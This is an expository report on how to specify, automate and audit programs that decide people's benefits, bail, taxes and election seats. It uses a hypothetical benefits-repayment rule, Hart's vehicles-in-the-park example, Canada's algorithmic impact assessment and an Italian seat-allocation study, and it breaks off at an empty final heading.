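# Specifying and auditing programs that make consequential decisions about people

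## What a deciding program is and why its mistakes differ from a person's

A deciding program is software whose output settles, or largely settles, what happens to a person, such as whether she gets a benefit, a job interview, bail, or a bill. Some of these programs are lists of conditions that officials dictated. Others are statistical formulas fitted to past cases, and the newest read a file and write a ruling in ordinary English. Anyone who writes, buys or checks one needs a specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, so that an examiner can judge whether its behaviour is right or wrong. Laws and policies seldom supply one, because they leave people to settle many questions case by case, while a program needs instructions for every case in advance.

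### The repayment judge

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency sometimes pays people too much and wants a program to decide whether each overpaid person must repay. Its one-sentence rule is that an overpaid person must repay unless the agency caused the error and the person could not have known, or repayment would cause hardship.

Suppose a clerk mistyped a cleaner's weekly hours, and the agency overpaid her by $90 a month for seven months and now wants the $630 back. A human judge asks her whether she noticed. She says she gave up on the second page of the six-page award letter, and the judge, who has seen the letter, believes her. She also tells the judge that she has about $400 in savings and is behind with the rent. The judge rules that she need not repay. To decide this, the judge didn't have to say at what level of savings hardship begins, or how long a letter must be before a reader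 may give up on it. Those questions can wait until a later case raises them, and most of them will never come up.

The programmer cannot wait. Even setting aside the ambiguities in the sentence itself, the following need answers before the first file arrives.

| Question | The human judge, on the day | The programmer, beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as hardship? | Looks at this person's rent, debts and children, and says yes or no | Writes a formula, such as savings below a fixed sum, that will run on everyone |
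| Who caused the error? | Reads the file and may question the clerk | Picks a field in the agency's database and trusts whoever filled it in |
| Could the person have known? | Asks her, and listens | Decides which records count as proof, such as a letter stating the correct amount |
| What if a fact is missing? | Adjourns and asks for a bank statement | Chooses a default: repay, do not repay, or send the file to an official |

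The last row is the easiest to overlook. If the code treats an empty savings field as zero, everybody with an incomplete file counts as being in hardship and keeps the money. If the code instead requires the person to prove hardship, everybody with an incomplete file pays. Either result may come from a default setting in the programming language, without anybody having chosen it.

The judge in this story has discretion, the power that law or policy gives an official to choose between outcomes based on the particular case. Automation gives that power to other people, who exercise it earlier. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe the same shift across government, where software now encodes choices that individual officials used to make case by case. Officials can still keep some of the power. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should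 Computers Replace Judges?*, an early thought experiment by an American law professor, observed that a question like "was the driver negligent?" mixes law with fact, and that a human fact-finder can decide it and the answer can be typed in. The repayment judge could work that way too. An official would enter "hardship: yes" and the program would do the rest, but the official would already have made most of the decision.

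### Three kinds of deciding program

Rystrøm and colleagues sort the AI systems used by public bodies into five classes. They separate two classes only where the difference changes what people can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic behind it. Three kinds are enough for this report.

A rule-based program follows decision rules that people wrote. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which work out who is eligible for public benefits, are rule-based. A rule-based repayment judge would apply a short list of conditions. For example, it would require no repayment if the error field reads "agency" and the file holds no letter stating the right amount. Otherwise, it would compare the person's savings with a fixed sum.

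A learned model has a decision rule that a computer fitted to past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability, and an auditor can read the weights. Even experts cannot usefully read the weights of more complicated models, so Rystrøm and colleagues put those in a separate class. Their example is a résumé screener that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés and later scrapped. It marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges. A learned repayment judge would be built by finding the weights that best reproduce several thousand old rulings. Nobody would write down a definition of hardship, but the weights would contain an implicit one based on whatever the old judges did, including their mistakes.

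A language model is trained on text, and it takes a case and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a written answer. New York City used one in its MyCity chatbot, which gave business owners the wrong advice that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot didn't decide anyone's case, but Nevada's unemployment agency plans to use a tool developed with Google to recommend decisions in individual appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the procedure. The agency holds appeal hearings over Zoom and feeds the transcripts to the tool, which compares them with earlier cases and with state and federal law and recommends a decision. A human referee then checks the recommendation. In March 2026 the agency expected to start using the tool within weeks.

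It is useful to distinguish between kinds of deciding programs because people readily argue from one kind to another. A scandal over an opaque risk score, for example, is little evidence about a benefits calculator whose rules are all written down. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 31 percent motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, while 41 percent drew conclusions broader than the studied system could support.

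### Five places where a decision can go wrong

When the cleaner receives a bill she should not have received, the fault may lie in any of five places.

- The aim: the agency built the program to recover as much money as possible, although the law tells it to spare some people.
- The rule: the specification defines hardship as savings under $300, so $400 in the bank counts against her however much rent she owes.
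- The code: the programmer typed "greater than" for "less than", and the program excuses people with savings and bills people without.
- The input facts: the database names her as the cause of an error that a clerk made.
- The use made of the output: the agency meant the program to produce drafts, but officials send them out unread.

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, separates two meanings of "correct". A program may be correct because it follows the rules it was given, or because those rules are the right ones. Engineers usually mean the first. Anyone who compares the program with its specification can find the reversed sign, but that comparison won't reveal a bad aim or a bad rule. Even if a program is correct in both senses, the cleaner may still get her bill because the clerk's entry was false or because nobody read the draft.

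Real failures fall in several of these places. The trouble with the American benefits platforms typically came from wrongly coded rules, or from software that distorted the policy it was meant to carry out. When Nevada tried its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes missed part of the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director said that both faults had since been fixed. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the code implements the rule correctly and all the facts are true. The rule refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, and it ends up refusing women who took maternity leave, a problem that an examiner looking only for bugs would miss.

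### How a program's errors differ from a person's

People also make all five kinds of mistake, but theirs differ from a program's mainly in how they are distributed. Suppose a thousand people are in the cleaner's position, the law excuses all of them, and the chance of getting such a case wrong is one in twenty. If many human judges hear the cases and err independently, about 50 people get a wrong bill, and the number will rarely be far from 50. If a program decides all the cases instead, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that it mishandles this type of case, the expected number of wrong bills is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand. With *N* cases and an error chance *p*, the average is *Np* either way. The standard deviation is √(*Np*(1−*p*)) for the independent judges, which is about 7 here, and *N*√(*p*(1−*p*)) for the program, which is about 218.

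The contrast between people and programs is somewhat less sharp than this. Human judges attend the same training and read the same guidance, so their errors are not independent, and a language model may answer the same file differently on two runs. But a rule-based program or an ordinary learned model does come close to making a given mistake either in every matching case or in none.

Scattered errors are also easier to notice. If two neighbours with the same facts get different rulings, one of them complains. If a program wrongly bills both, they see no difference that would alert them to the mistake. Running the case again doesn't expose the error either, as the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket learned in 1996. The rocket carried a backup copy of its guidance software in case the active copy failed. Kroll recounts that a number too large for its storage format crashed the backup, and the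 active copy, which was running the same computation, crashed almost immediately afterward. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

When people apply rules themselves, they ignore those that make no sense in the case before them. When employees follow every rule to the letter, as they sometimes do in a labour dispute, work stops. Palme argues in *Can Computers Decide what is Legal and Illegal?* that software removes this discretion, and that designers of quite ordinary programs therefore make rules without anyone having appointed them to do so. His example is a breath analyser that stops a car from starting. A woman who has drunk a little cannot then drive her husband to hospital with a heart attack. Palme would rather have the device report the violation, so that a human judge can decide afterwards whether the drive was justified.

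Nevada's referee is meant to supply that kind of judgement before the ruling goes out. The state's contract required the tool's decisions to be right nine times in ten, as judged by state workers, so a tool that only just met the standard would give the referee a wrong draft in one of every ten appeals. The referee may not catch it. State senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." He was speaking of reliance on AI generally, but the worry also applies to an official who has just agreed with nine drafts in a row.

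Then there is the question of whose mistake it was. A human judge signs the ruling. Behind the cleaner's bill stand a legislature that wrote "hardship" and gave no figure, an official who supplied one, a vendor who built the system, and a programmer who let an empty field count as "not proved". Each of them did something defensible. The Ariane inquiry ended in much the same place: it spread responsibility over several functions, many of which could have exposed the fault beforehand, and none of which did, because each kept to its own part of the project. A language model lengthens the chain, since its developer and the company that hosts it each control a part of the result. (Who is liable in law is a separate question.)

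Still, a program is in some ways much easier to examine and correct than a bench of judges. A judge asked whether the length of the letter made the difference may sincerely reconstruct an answer, whereas an examiner can change that one fact in a program's input and run the case again. The agency can rerun a thousand old cases overnight, and once it corrects the faulty line, the correction applies to every later case in every office. D'Amato argued that if the results seem irrational, a legislature can pass a new statute that reprograms the computer and changes the whole line of cases. To repair past decisions, the agency also needs a decision log, a stored record of the inputs, program version, output and human steps for each decision. Without one, it will not know whom to refund.

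These advantages shrink as the program becomes harder to read. Anyone competent can inspect a rule-based program, although most readers cannot follow thousands of intersecting rules. With an opaque learned model, examiners have to test its behaviour instead. An agency that rents a language model from a supplier usually cannot see how it was trained. Rystrøm and colleagues also warn that the reasons the model writes out may not reflect what produced the answer.

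### The early debate on computer judges

People argued over whether computers should act as judges long before computers were able to. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed when psychiatrists proposed treating patients with it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a computer judge was among the prospects he called "a monstrous obscenity". He would have objected even to a repayment judge that made no errors. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review, he said he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain, but he feared that people treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects.

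D'Amato replied the following year, largely on grounds of cost. He argued that most people could not afford a therapist, so their alternative to the computer was nothing, and whoever wanted to forbid it should show that it did harm. He admitted that the analogy fails for courts, where the parties do not pay the judge. So he proposed beginning with just procedure, jurisdiction and the choice of which state's law applies, where litigation is expensive and, as he put it, the worst a computer can do is perpetuate a mistake. He imagined a learned model that would fit a regression to the facts and outcomes of past cases and print a number, positive if the plaintiff wins and negative if the defendant does. A higher court might review every case between −0.05 and 0.05. He contrasted this model with TAXMAN, a rule-based program already running in 1977, which output yes or no depending on whether a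 corporate reorganisation met the terms of the tax code.

Smith (1998), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, objected that D'Amato's question presupposes that law is clear, stable and governed by rules. The objection is fair, although D'Amato had himself called this premise "bold". In the Netherlands, Jaap van den Herik argued in a 1991 lecture that computers would one day judge better than people, tentatively naming the year 2984. Schmidt (2007), in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?*, considered whether we should then let them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thought we should accept a computer judge if a panel of people finds its opinions at least as good as a human judge's, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018).

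Courts have since moved faster than van den Herik's timetable. In June, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case. In August, Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) described a complaint alleging that an American judge had relied wholly on AI for an order. The court held that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, applied even to such an order.

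## Deciding whether a program should make the decision

Before anyone writes code to decide repayment cases, the agency should find out whether its rule is one that a program can apply and an examiner can check. The answer may differ between clauses. If "the agency caused the error" is suitable for a program but "hardship" is not, the agency can automate the first and leave the second to an official.

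### Does the law prescribe the steps or only limit the result?

*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) sorts legal rules by what they constrain. A process-constrained rule sets the steps that lead to the decision. In the standard example, income tax, the taxpayer declares her income and the statute prescribes each calculation of the amount due. A result-constrained rule limits only the outcome. For example, an employer may choose staff by interview, examination or gut feeling, as long as the choices do not discriminate against a protected group.

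These rules call for different checks. A lawyer can work out the correct answer to a tax case by hand, so an examiner can compare the program's answers with the lawyer's, or read the code beside the statute. With a hiring program, the examiner can ignore the code and look at the program's decisions, but discrimination usually shows up only across many applicants. The employer therefore has to keep a log of all its decisions, and the check comes after people have already lost the jobs. Merigoux points out that even where an examiner can check results one at a time, somebody must decide the case again whenever a result fails.

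Designers can build a limit on a program's results into its steps. French law requires universities to admit a minimum percentage of students on state scholarships. The designers of Parcoursup, the national admissions system, wrote that quota into the matching algorithm and published a description of how it works. In principle, an examiner can therefore check the process before anyone applies. Other researchers tried to prove that the code matches the description, but they ran into technical difficulties and did not finish.

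The distinction also affects which kind of program to buy. A learned model may be acceptable for hiring, where the law prescribes no steps. An agency that used one to compute income tax would be replacing the steps the legislature enacted with learned weights, so it would not be applying the statute even if the model got 99 bills in 100 right. The repayment rule is process-constrained because it names conditions and what follows from each. If the law also forbade the agency to bill disabled people more often than others in the same position, the rule would be of both kinds. A program can satisfy one constraint and break the other, so the specification has to state both.

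### How much does the law leave open?

The repayment rule prescribes its steps, but one of them is to decide whether repayment would cause hardship, and the rule doesn't specify how the programmer should do that. Lawyers call such a provision a standard and contrast it with a rule in the narrow sense, such as "savings under $500". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a judge works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore save effort when the same question comes up thousands of times, because lawmakers only have to answer it once. When cases are rare and unlike one another, most of that work would be wasted.

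Even a narrow rule leaves some cases open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of unclear cases that somebody has to decide. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this the open texture of law and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is unsettled for the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but never considered how much quiet to give up for children in electric toy cars. A programmer who defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor has decided to ban those toy cars, probably without noticing.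 Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, doubted that even the core is settled. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but probably nobody meant the rule to keep it out.

Yet tax software such as TurboTax does reach legal conclusions, and tax authorities accept them. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) tried to reconcile this success with lawyers' belief that legal reasoning involves too much judgement for a computer. He argued that contemporary computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are relatively determinate, meaning that people can predict them before an official rules. Determinacy depends on how many choices officials have, such as which law to apply, how to read it and whether to make an exception. Much of it comes from settled practice. For example, income tax is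 computable partly because officials refrain from challenging people who relied on the published rules. If officials routinely challenged them, TurboTax would become unreliable even if the tax code stayed the same.

The agency can test for this cheaply by giving two experienced referees the same hundred old files and counting how often they agree about hardship. If they nearly always agree, a formula may be able to reproduce their decisions. If they disagree on forty files, there is no settled practice to reproduce, so a programmer who writes a formula is making policy.

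Surden wrote before language models, which will readily answer unsettled legal questions, such as whether a rule covers roller skates. His point now applies more to checking a computer's answer than to producing one, because an examiner still needs a settled answer to compare it with. Predicting how judges will rule does not provide that settled answer. Surden cites a contest in which a statistical model correctly predicted 75 percent of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with 59 percent for legal experts, but the model's predictions would not explain to a losing party why she ought to lose.

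Lawmakers can also change the law so that a program can make the decision. According to SCL's *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation*, officials in several branches of Norwegian administration are replacing discretionary facts in the law with fixed ones that a program can fetch from a machine-readable source. This makes the program easier to specify, but it disadvantages people whom the fixed fact describes badly. For instance, if the law defined a "partner" as an adult registered at the same address, two flatmates would count as partners.

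An agency may not be free to make such a change on its own. Where a statute gives an official a discretion, English courts hold that she must use it and acts unlawfully if she "fetters" it by applying a fixed policy to everyone. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had power to give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a department with many applications may adopt a policy if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the ministry had listened to British Oxygen. A program that compares a price with £25 cannot consider new arguments. Adding conditions to the formula would not help, since the duty is to consider arguments that nobody foresaw when writing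 it. The ministry could use the program for ordinary applications only if an official with power to depart from the policy heard applicants who had something new to say.

### Does the decision depend on predicting someone's future?

The repayment judge must mostly establish facts about the past, such as who made the error and what the cleaner could have known. Suppose the agency instead trains a model to predict who would default on repayment, and waives those people's debts. That program would be what *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and deciding about that individual based on the prediction. In the paper's college admissions example, admitting the applicants whom a model predicts will get the highest first-year grades counts as predictive optimization.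 Using a written cut-off on test scores does not, and neither does using a model that imitates past admissions officers.

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to such programs. The most basic is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The decision may also change the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. The data may contain only a proxy for the outcome of interest, such as arrests when courts want to know who will commit crimes. The people in the data may also differ from the people the program will judge. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail score, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is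 less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Even with suitable data, many social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial score used in American bail decisions, had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple formula using two of them predicted nearly as well. The remaining objections are that error rates differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can fully fix, that giving people a proper right to contest decisions uses up the savings from automation, and that people adapt to the score. An American proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after transplant failed partly for this last reason. Patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have given them less reason to look after the kidneys they had.

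The four researchers drew 47 possible cases of predictive optimization from 387 articles and reports, and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS and the Allegheny family score. They report concrete or partial evidence for every objection against each of the eight programs. "Partial" evidence may come from a similar program or from the researchers' own analysis, which makes this striking result weaker than it sounds. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a program before using it, and they supply 27 questions to guide that justification.

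Defenders reply that the alternatives are no better. Johnson and Zhang point out that officials who write eligibility categories by hand seldom state their goals precisely or test whether the categories serve them, and that organised groups get their own members added. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but they think officials could test their rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Another defence is that some decisions need only a forecast. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know if it will rain, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say none of the real decisions they examined worked like this.

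A more promising reply is to change what the model predicts. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* recommends estimating what would happen to a person under each available decision, so that officials and the public can debate the options. The agency would estimate how the cleaner would fare with the bill and without it. This answers the most basic objection, but it requires experiments or stronger assumptions, and sometimes years of waiting for outcomes. All four critics later joined Liu, Raji and colleagues in writing *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which treats a prediction system in use as a policy intervention and argues for evaluating it as one.

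Sometimes individual predictions are unnecessary. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model of aid in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Where poor people live close together, helping the whole neighbourhood already reaches most of them. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce places, with a draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they would not use a lottery to set bail.

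### How consistent are the people a program would replace?

The first argument for automation is that officials treat similar people very differently. In the Second Circuit sentencing study of 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent 50 federal judges the same case files and asked what sentence they would impose. In one extortion case the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared American immigration judges who heard asylum claims from the same country in the same court. One judge granted 5 percent of Colombian claims and another granted 88 percent. Claims differ, but chance is unlikely to have sent one judge nearly all the weak ones. An auditor who found this much variation in a program's decisions would not let the program stay in use.

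The best-known evidence that a program could improve on judges comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges deciding on release to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date. To compare the model with the judges, they had to deal with missing outcomes, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

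The researchers relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and the court assigns cases to them more or less by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, then hypothetically jailed those the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. Because all of these defendants had gone free, the record showed whether each returned to court, and the researchers could compare missed court dates under the model directly with those under the stricter judge. They also ran a simulation over all defendants, in which they estimated how the jailed ones would have behaved. Using the model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the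 riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to return.

This design largely answers one of the seven objections, that developers see outcomes only for people someone has already let through, but it does not answer the objection about interventions. Some people miss court because they forget the date or cannot get there, and a study of whom to jail cannot show whether a reminder would have worked as well as jail. The gains also come from a simulation in which judges could not ignore the model.

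Volokh's panel test would extend the comparison from predictions to judgments. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he specifies that the panel should not know which opinions come from the program. He argues that if the program passes, it should not matter whether it understands anything, since nobody can inspect a human judge's understanding either. The argument is strong if the panel can tell a good opinion from one that merely reads well, but readers who have not seen the case file may be persuaded by an opinion that misstates a fact in it.

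### Does a judge have to be a person?

Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges did not depend on their making errors, and others have since put it in more legal terms. Lucy's *Algorithms and adjudication* (2023) argues that those who promise certainty from algorithmic judges misdescribe the job. In hard appeals the law leaves room for choice, and lawyers expect the judge to exercise judgement within it. In his view, a system without that judgement would replace adjudication rather than improve it. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) adds that in a democracy those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, which a program cannot be.

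On this view the cleaner is owed a person who can be called on to answer her, and a better-written opinion can't replace that person. Van den Herik had predicted that after three months of impeccable advice a computer would become the judge, whatever anyone thought about it. Schmidt doubted this, because computers already played excellent chess and people had not handed their tournaments over to them. People hold tournaments partly because they want to play, and they may want a hearing partly because they want a person to hear them, though that probably depends on the question. Few taxpayers want to discuss the multiplication on their tax return, but the cleaner may well want to discuss why she stopped reading on page two. Lucy's argument concerns hard appeals, and it has little force where the law leaves no room for choice.

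### How Canada makes the choice

Canada's federal government has turned much of this into a questionnaire. Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of a system's design and again before using it, and publish the final results. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Up to 55 of the risk points come from questions about data, and up to 52 from questions about effects on people, including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The score places the system at one of four levels, which determine what the department must do. The last two columns below come from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

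| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Who could decide (2023 text) | Special approval (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The program alone | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The program alone | None |
| III | High | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

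Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive still requires more human involvement and expert review at higher impact levels.

A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score, which can move a system near a boundary to a lower level. For example, a system with 96 risk points, or 57 percent, is at Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 81.6 points, or 48 percent, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, good consultation and paperwork could therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the true one. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions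 it lowers the score of a department that does not know the answer.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency among the excluded institutions, so some of the country's most computable law falls outside the directive. The directive also does not cover systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. For covered systems, departments explain in the questionnaire why they want to automate, but no score leads to a refusal. Under the 2023 text, a department could go ahead even at Level IV if the Treasury Board approved and a human made the final decision. By contrast, Wang and colleagues would stop any developer who could not answer their 27 questions satisfactorily.

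## Turning a written rule into code

To automate the agency's repayment rule, a programmer has to turn one sentence into code: an overpaid person must repay unless the agency caused the error and the person could not have known, or repayment would cause hardship. Merigoux distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity in legal texts. Syntactic ambiguity concerns how the words of a sentence group together. Structural ambiguity concerns the order in which provisions apply, such as which of two conflicting sections overrides the other. Conceptual ambiguity concerns terms that lawmakers left open on purpose, such as "hardship".

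### Where the brackets go

Let A stand for "the agency caused the error", K for "the person could not have known" and H for "repayment would cause hardship". Two formulas for excusing a person fit the sentence. The broad reading, (A and K) or H, excuses anyone for whom repayment would cause hardship. The narrow reading, A and (K or H), excuses them only if the agency caused the error.

| A: agency's error | K: could not have known | H: hardship | Broad: (A and K) or H | Narrow: A and (K or H) |
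|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | excused | excused |
| yes | yes | no | excused | excused |
| yes | no | yes | excused | excused |
| yes | no | no | repays | repays |
| no | yes | yes | **excused** | **repays** |
| no | yes | no | repays | repays |
| no | no | yes | **excused** | **repays** |
| no | no | no | repays | repays |

The formulas disagree in two of the eight cases, when the agency was not at fault and there is hardship. The cleaner is in the top row, so running the program on her file would not show which formula it contains. Running it on the file of a night porter who reported a pay rise two months late, and who has since fallen behind with his rent, would. There may be many people like him. If the agency overpays 10,000 people, 6,000 of them because of their own mistakes, and one in five of those 6,000 is in hardship, then the outcome of 1,200 cases depends on where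 the brackets are placed.

The comma before "or" favours the broad reading. So do most programming languages, which group "and" before "or" when the programmer leaves out the brackets. A programmer who types the sentence as it stands will get the broad reading without choosing it. One who draws a flowchart may well get the narrow reading, because the obvious first question is "Did the agency cause the error?" If "no" leads straight to "must repay", the program never reaches the question about the porter's rent. Both programmers would say they had followed the text. The legislators may not have agreed on a reading either, since those who wanted a general safety net and those who wanted extra protection for the agency's victims could all have voted for the same sentence.

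### The order in which provisions apply

Statutes often put a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Sarah Lawsky, an American tax scholar, argues in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017) that standard logic fits such texts badly because a conclusion, once derived, stays true. She proposes default logic, in which a more specific provision can defeat a conclusion. For example, section 163(a) of the US tax code lets taxpayers deduct all interest they pay. Section 163(h) denies individuals any deduction for personal interest, but exempts interest on a qualifying home loan. If a programmer gives the general rule and the denial equal priority, the two contradict each other about credit-card interest. If the program stops at the first section that applies, it lets everyone deduct that interest. The program handles both credit cards and mortgages correctly only if the denial defeats the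 general rule and the exemption then defeats the denial. Some programming languages made for law now build in this ordering.

When two provisions change an amount of money, their order can matter even when neither is an exception to the other. Suppose the repayment regulations halve a debt when the agency and the person share the blame, and also write off the first $100 of any debt. Two programs could both apply these provisions in full to a person who shares the blame for a $630 debt, but the person would pay $215 if the program halves the debt first and $265 if it writes off the $100 first.

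Italy's electoral law has a gap of this sort, and the order affects who sits in parliament. An earlier analysis by Crafa found at least three procedures that fit the law's text. To test that analysis, Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, built a program that carries out the law from raw votes to named deputies, and ran it on the September 2022 general election.

In the disputed step, officials distribute 245 proportional seats among 27 constituencies, having already worked out how many each party or coalition should have nationally. In Sardinia, for example, the Five Star Movement's votes were worth 1.68 seats. It gets one whole seat and is left with a fraction of 0.68. The leftover seats go to the largest fractions, but the law excludes any party that has already reached its national total. Whether a party has reached it depends on which constituencies officials have dealt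 with so far, and the law does not specify the order.

| Reading | Procedure | Result on the 2022 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Finish one constituency, then go to the next, excluding parties as they fill up | Depends on the order of the constituencies |
| Two-pass | Hand out whole seats everywhere, then leftover seats one constituency at a time, excluding parties as they fill up | Leaves two seats that no rule in the text can fill |
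| Official practice | Hand out whole seats everywhere, decide the exclusions once, hand out all leftover seats, then take back any surplus | Same in every order |

Sardinia comes 26th in the official worksheets and has two leftover seats. The centre-right coalition takes one with a fraction of 0.96. Under the official practice, Five Star takes the other. Under the sequential reading, Five Star already has 43 seats by then against a national total of 41, so the program skips it. Action–Italia Viva, a smaller list, has also reached its national total, so the seat goes to the centre-left with a fraction of 0.006, the smallest in the election. That seat brings the centre-left up to its own national total. In Trentino-Alto Adige, the last constituency, it therefore loses a seat that its fraction of 0.86 would have won, and the centre-right takes that seat with a fraction of 0.01. If the count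 had begun in Trentino-Alto Adige, no party would have reached its national total yet, and the centre-left would have won the seat.

After later adjustments, the sequential reading replaces four of the deputies elected under the official practice with four other people. Umberto Bossi, the founder of the League, would have lost his seat. Applying the sequential reading to the constituencies in reverse order would replace six deputies with six others, even though no votes had changed. Coppola also tried 1,000 random orders and got 560 different outcomes. In 29 percent of those orders, one or two seats stayed empty because no rule in the text could fill them. An earlier law that used the two-pass procedure also left seats unassigned in 1994, 1996 and 2001.

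The computation looks reliable. When run according to official practice, the program gives the right winner in 389 of the 391 seats it covers, and the other two are among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee began investigating in 2025. It is less certain that the rival readings are legally valid. Coppola calls a reading "algorithmically admissible" if it performs exactly the operations in the text, in an order consistent with it. A court would also consider past practice, the rest of the statute and the constitution, and it might well accept only the official procedure, since a parliament whose membership depends on an arbitrary sequence is hard to defend. Real officials would not draw the order at random, so the 560 outcomes are not a forecast. Under the sequential reading, each party's seat total was also the same in the official order and in reverse, although it changed in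 some of the random orders.

The study does establish that the choice of procedure comes from manuals and habit, because the statute does not specify one. The passage contains no obscure words, so a lawyer checking it clause by clause could easily miss the gap, which appears only when somebody tries to carry out the instructions.

EU rules on lorry drivers' hours raise a similar problem for software that checks tachographs, the devices that record when a driver is at the wheel. Under those rules, a weekly rest that straddles two weeks may count towards either week but not both. Suppose a driver rests from Sunday noon to Tuesday morning and takes the next long rest on the following weekend. If the program counts the straddling rest towards the later week, the earlier week has no rest, and the program may report an offence. If it counts the rest towards the earlier week, both weeks have one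 and the driver has complied. An inspector with a paper record could try both, but a program will do so only if its programmer thought of it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined the EU regulation that tachograph software enforces, found it often unclear, and concluded that programmers were deciding what is legally correct in place of legislators.

### What programmers put into the gaps

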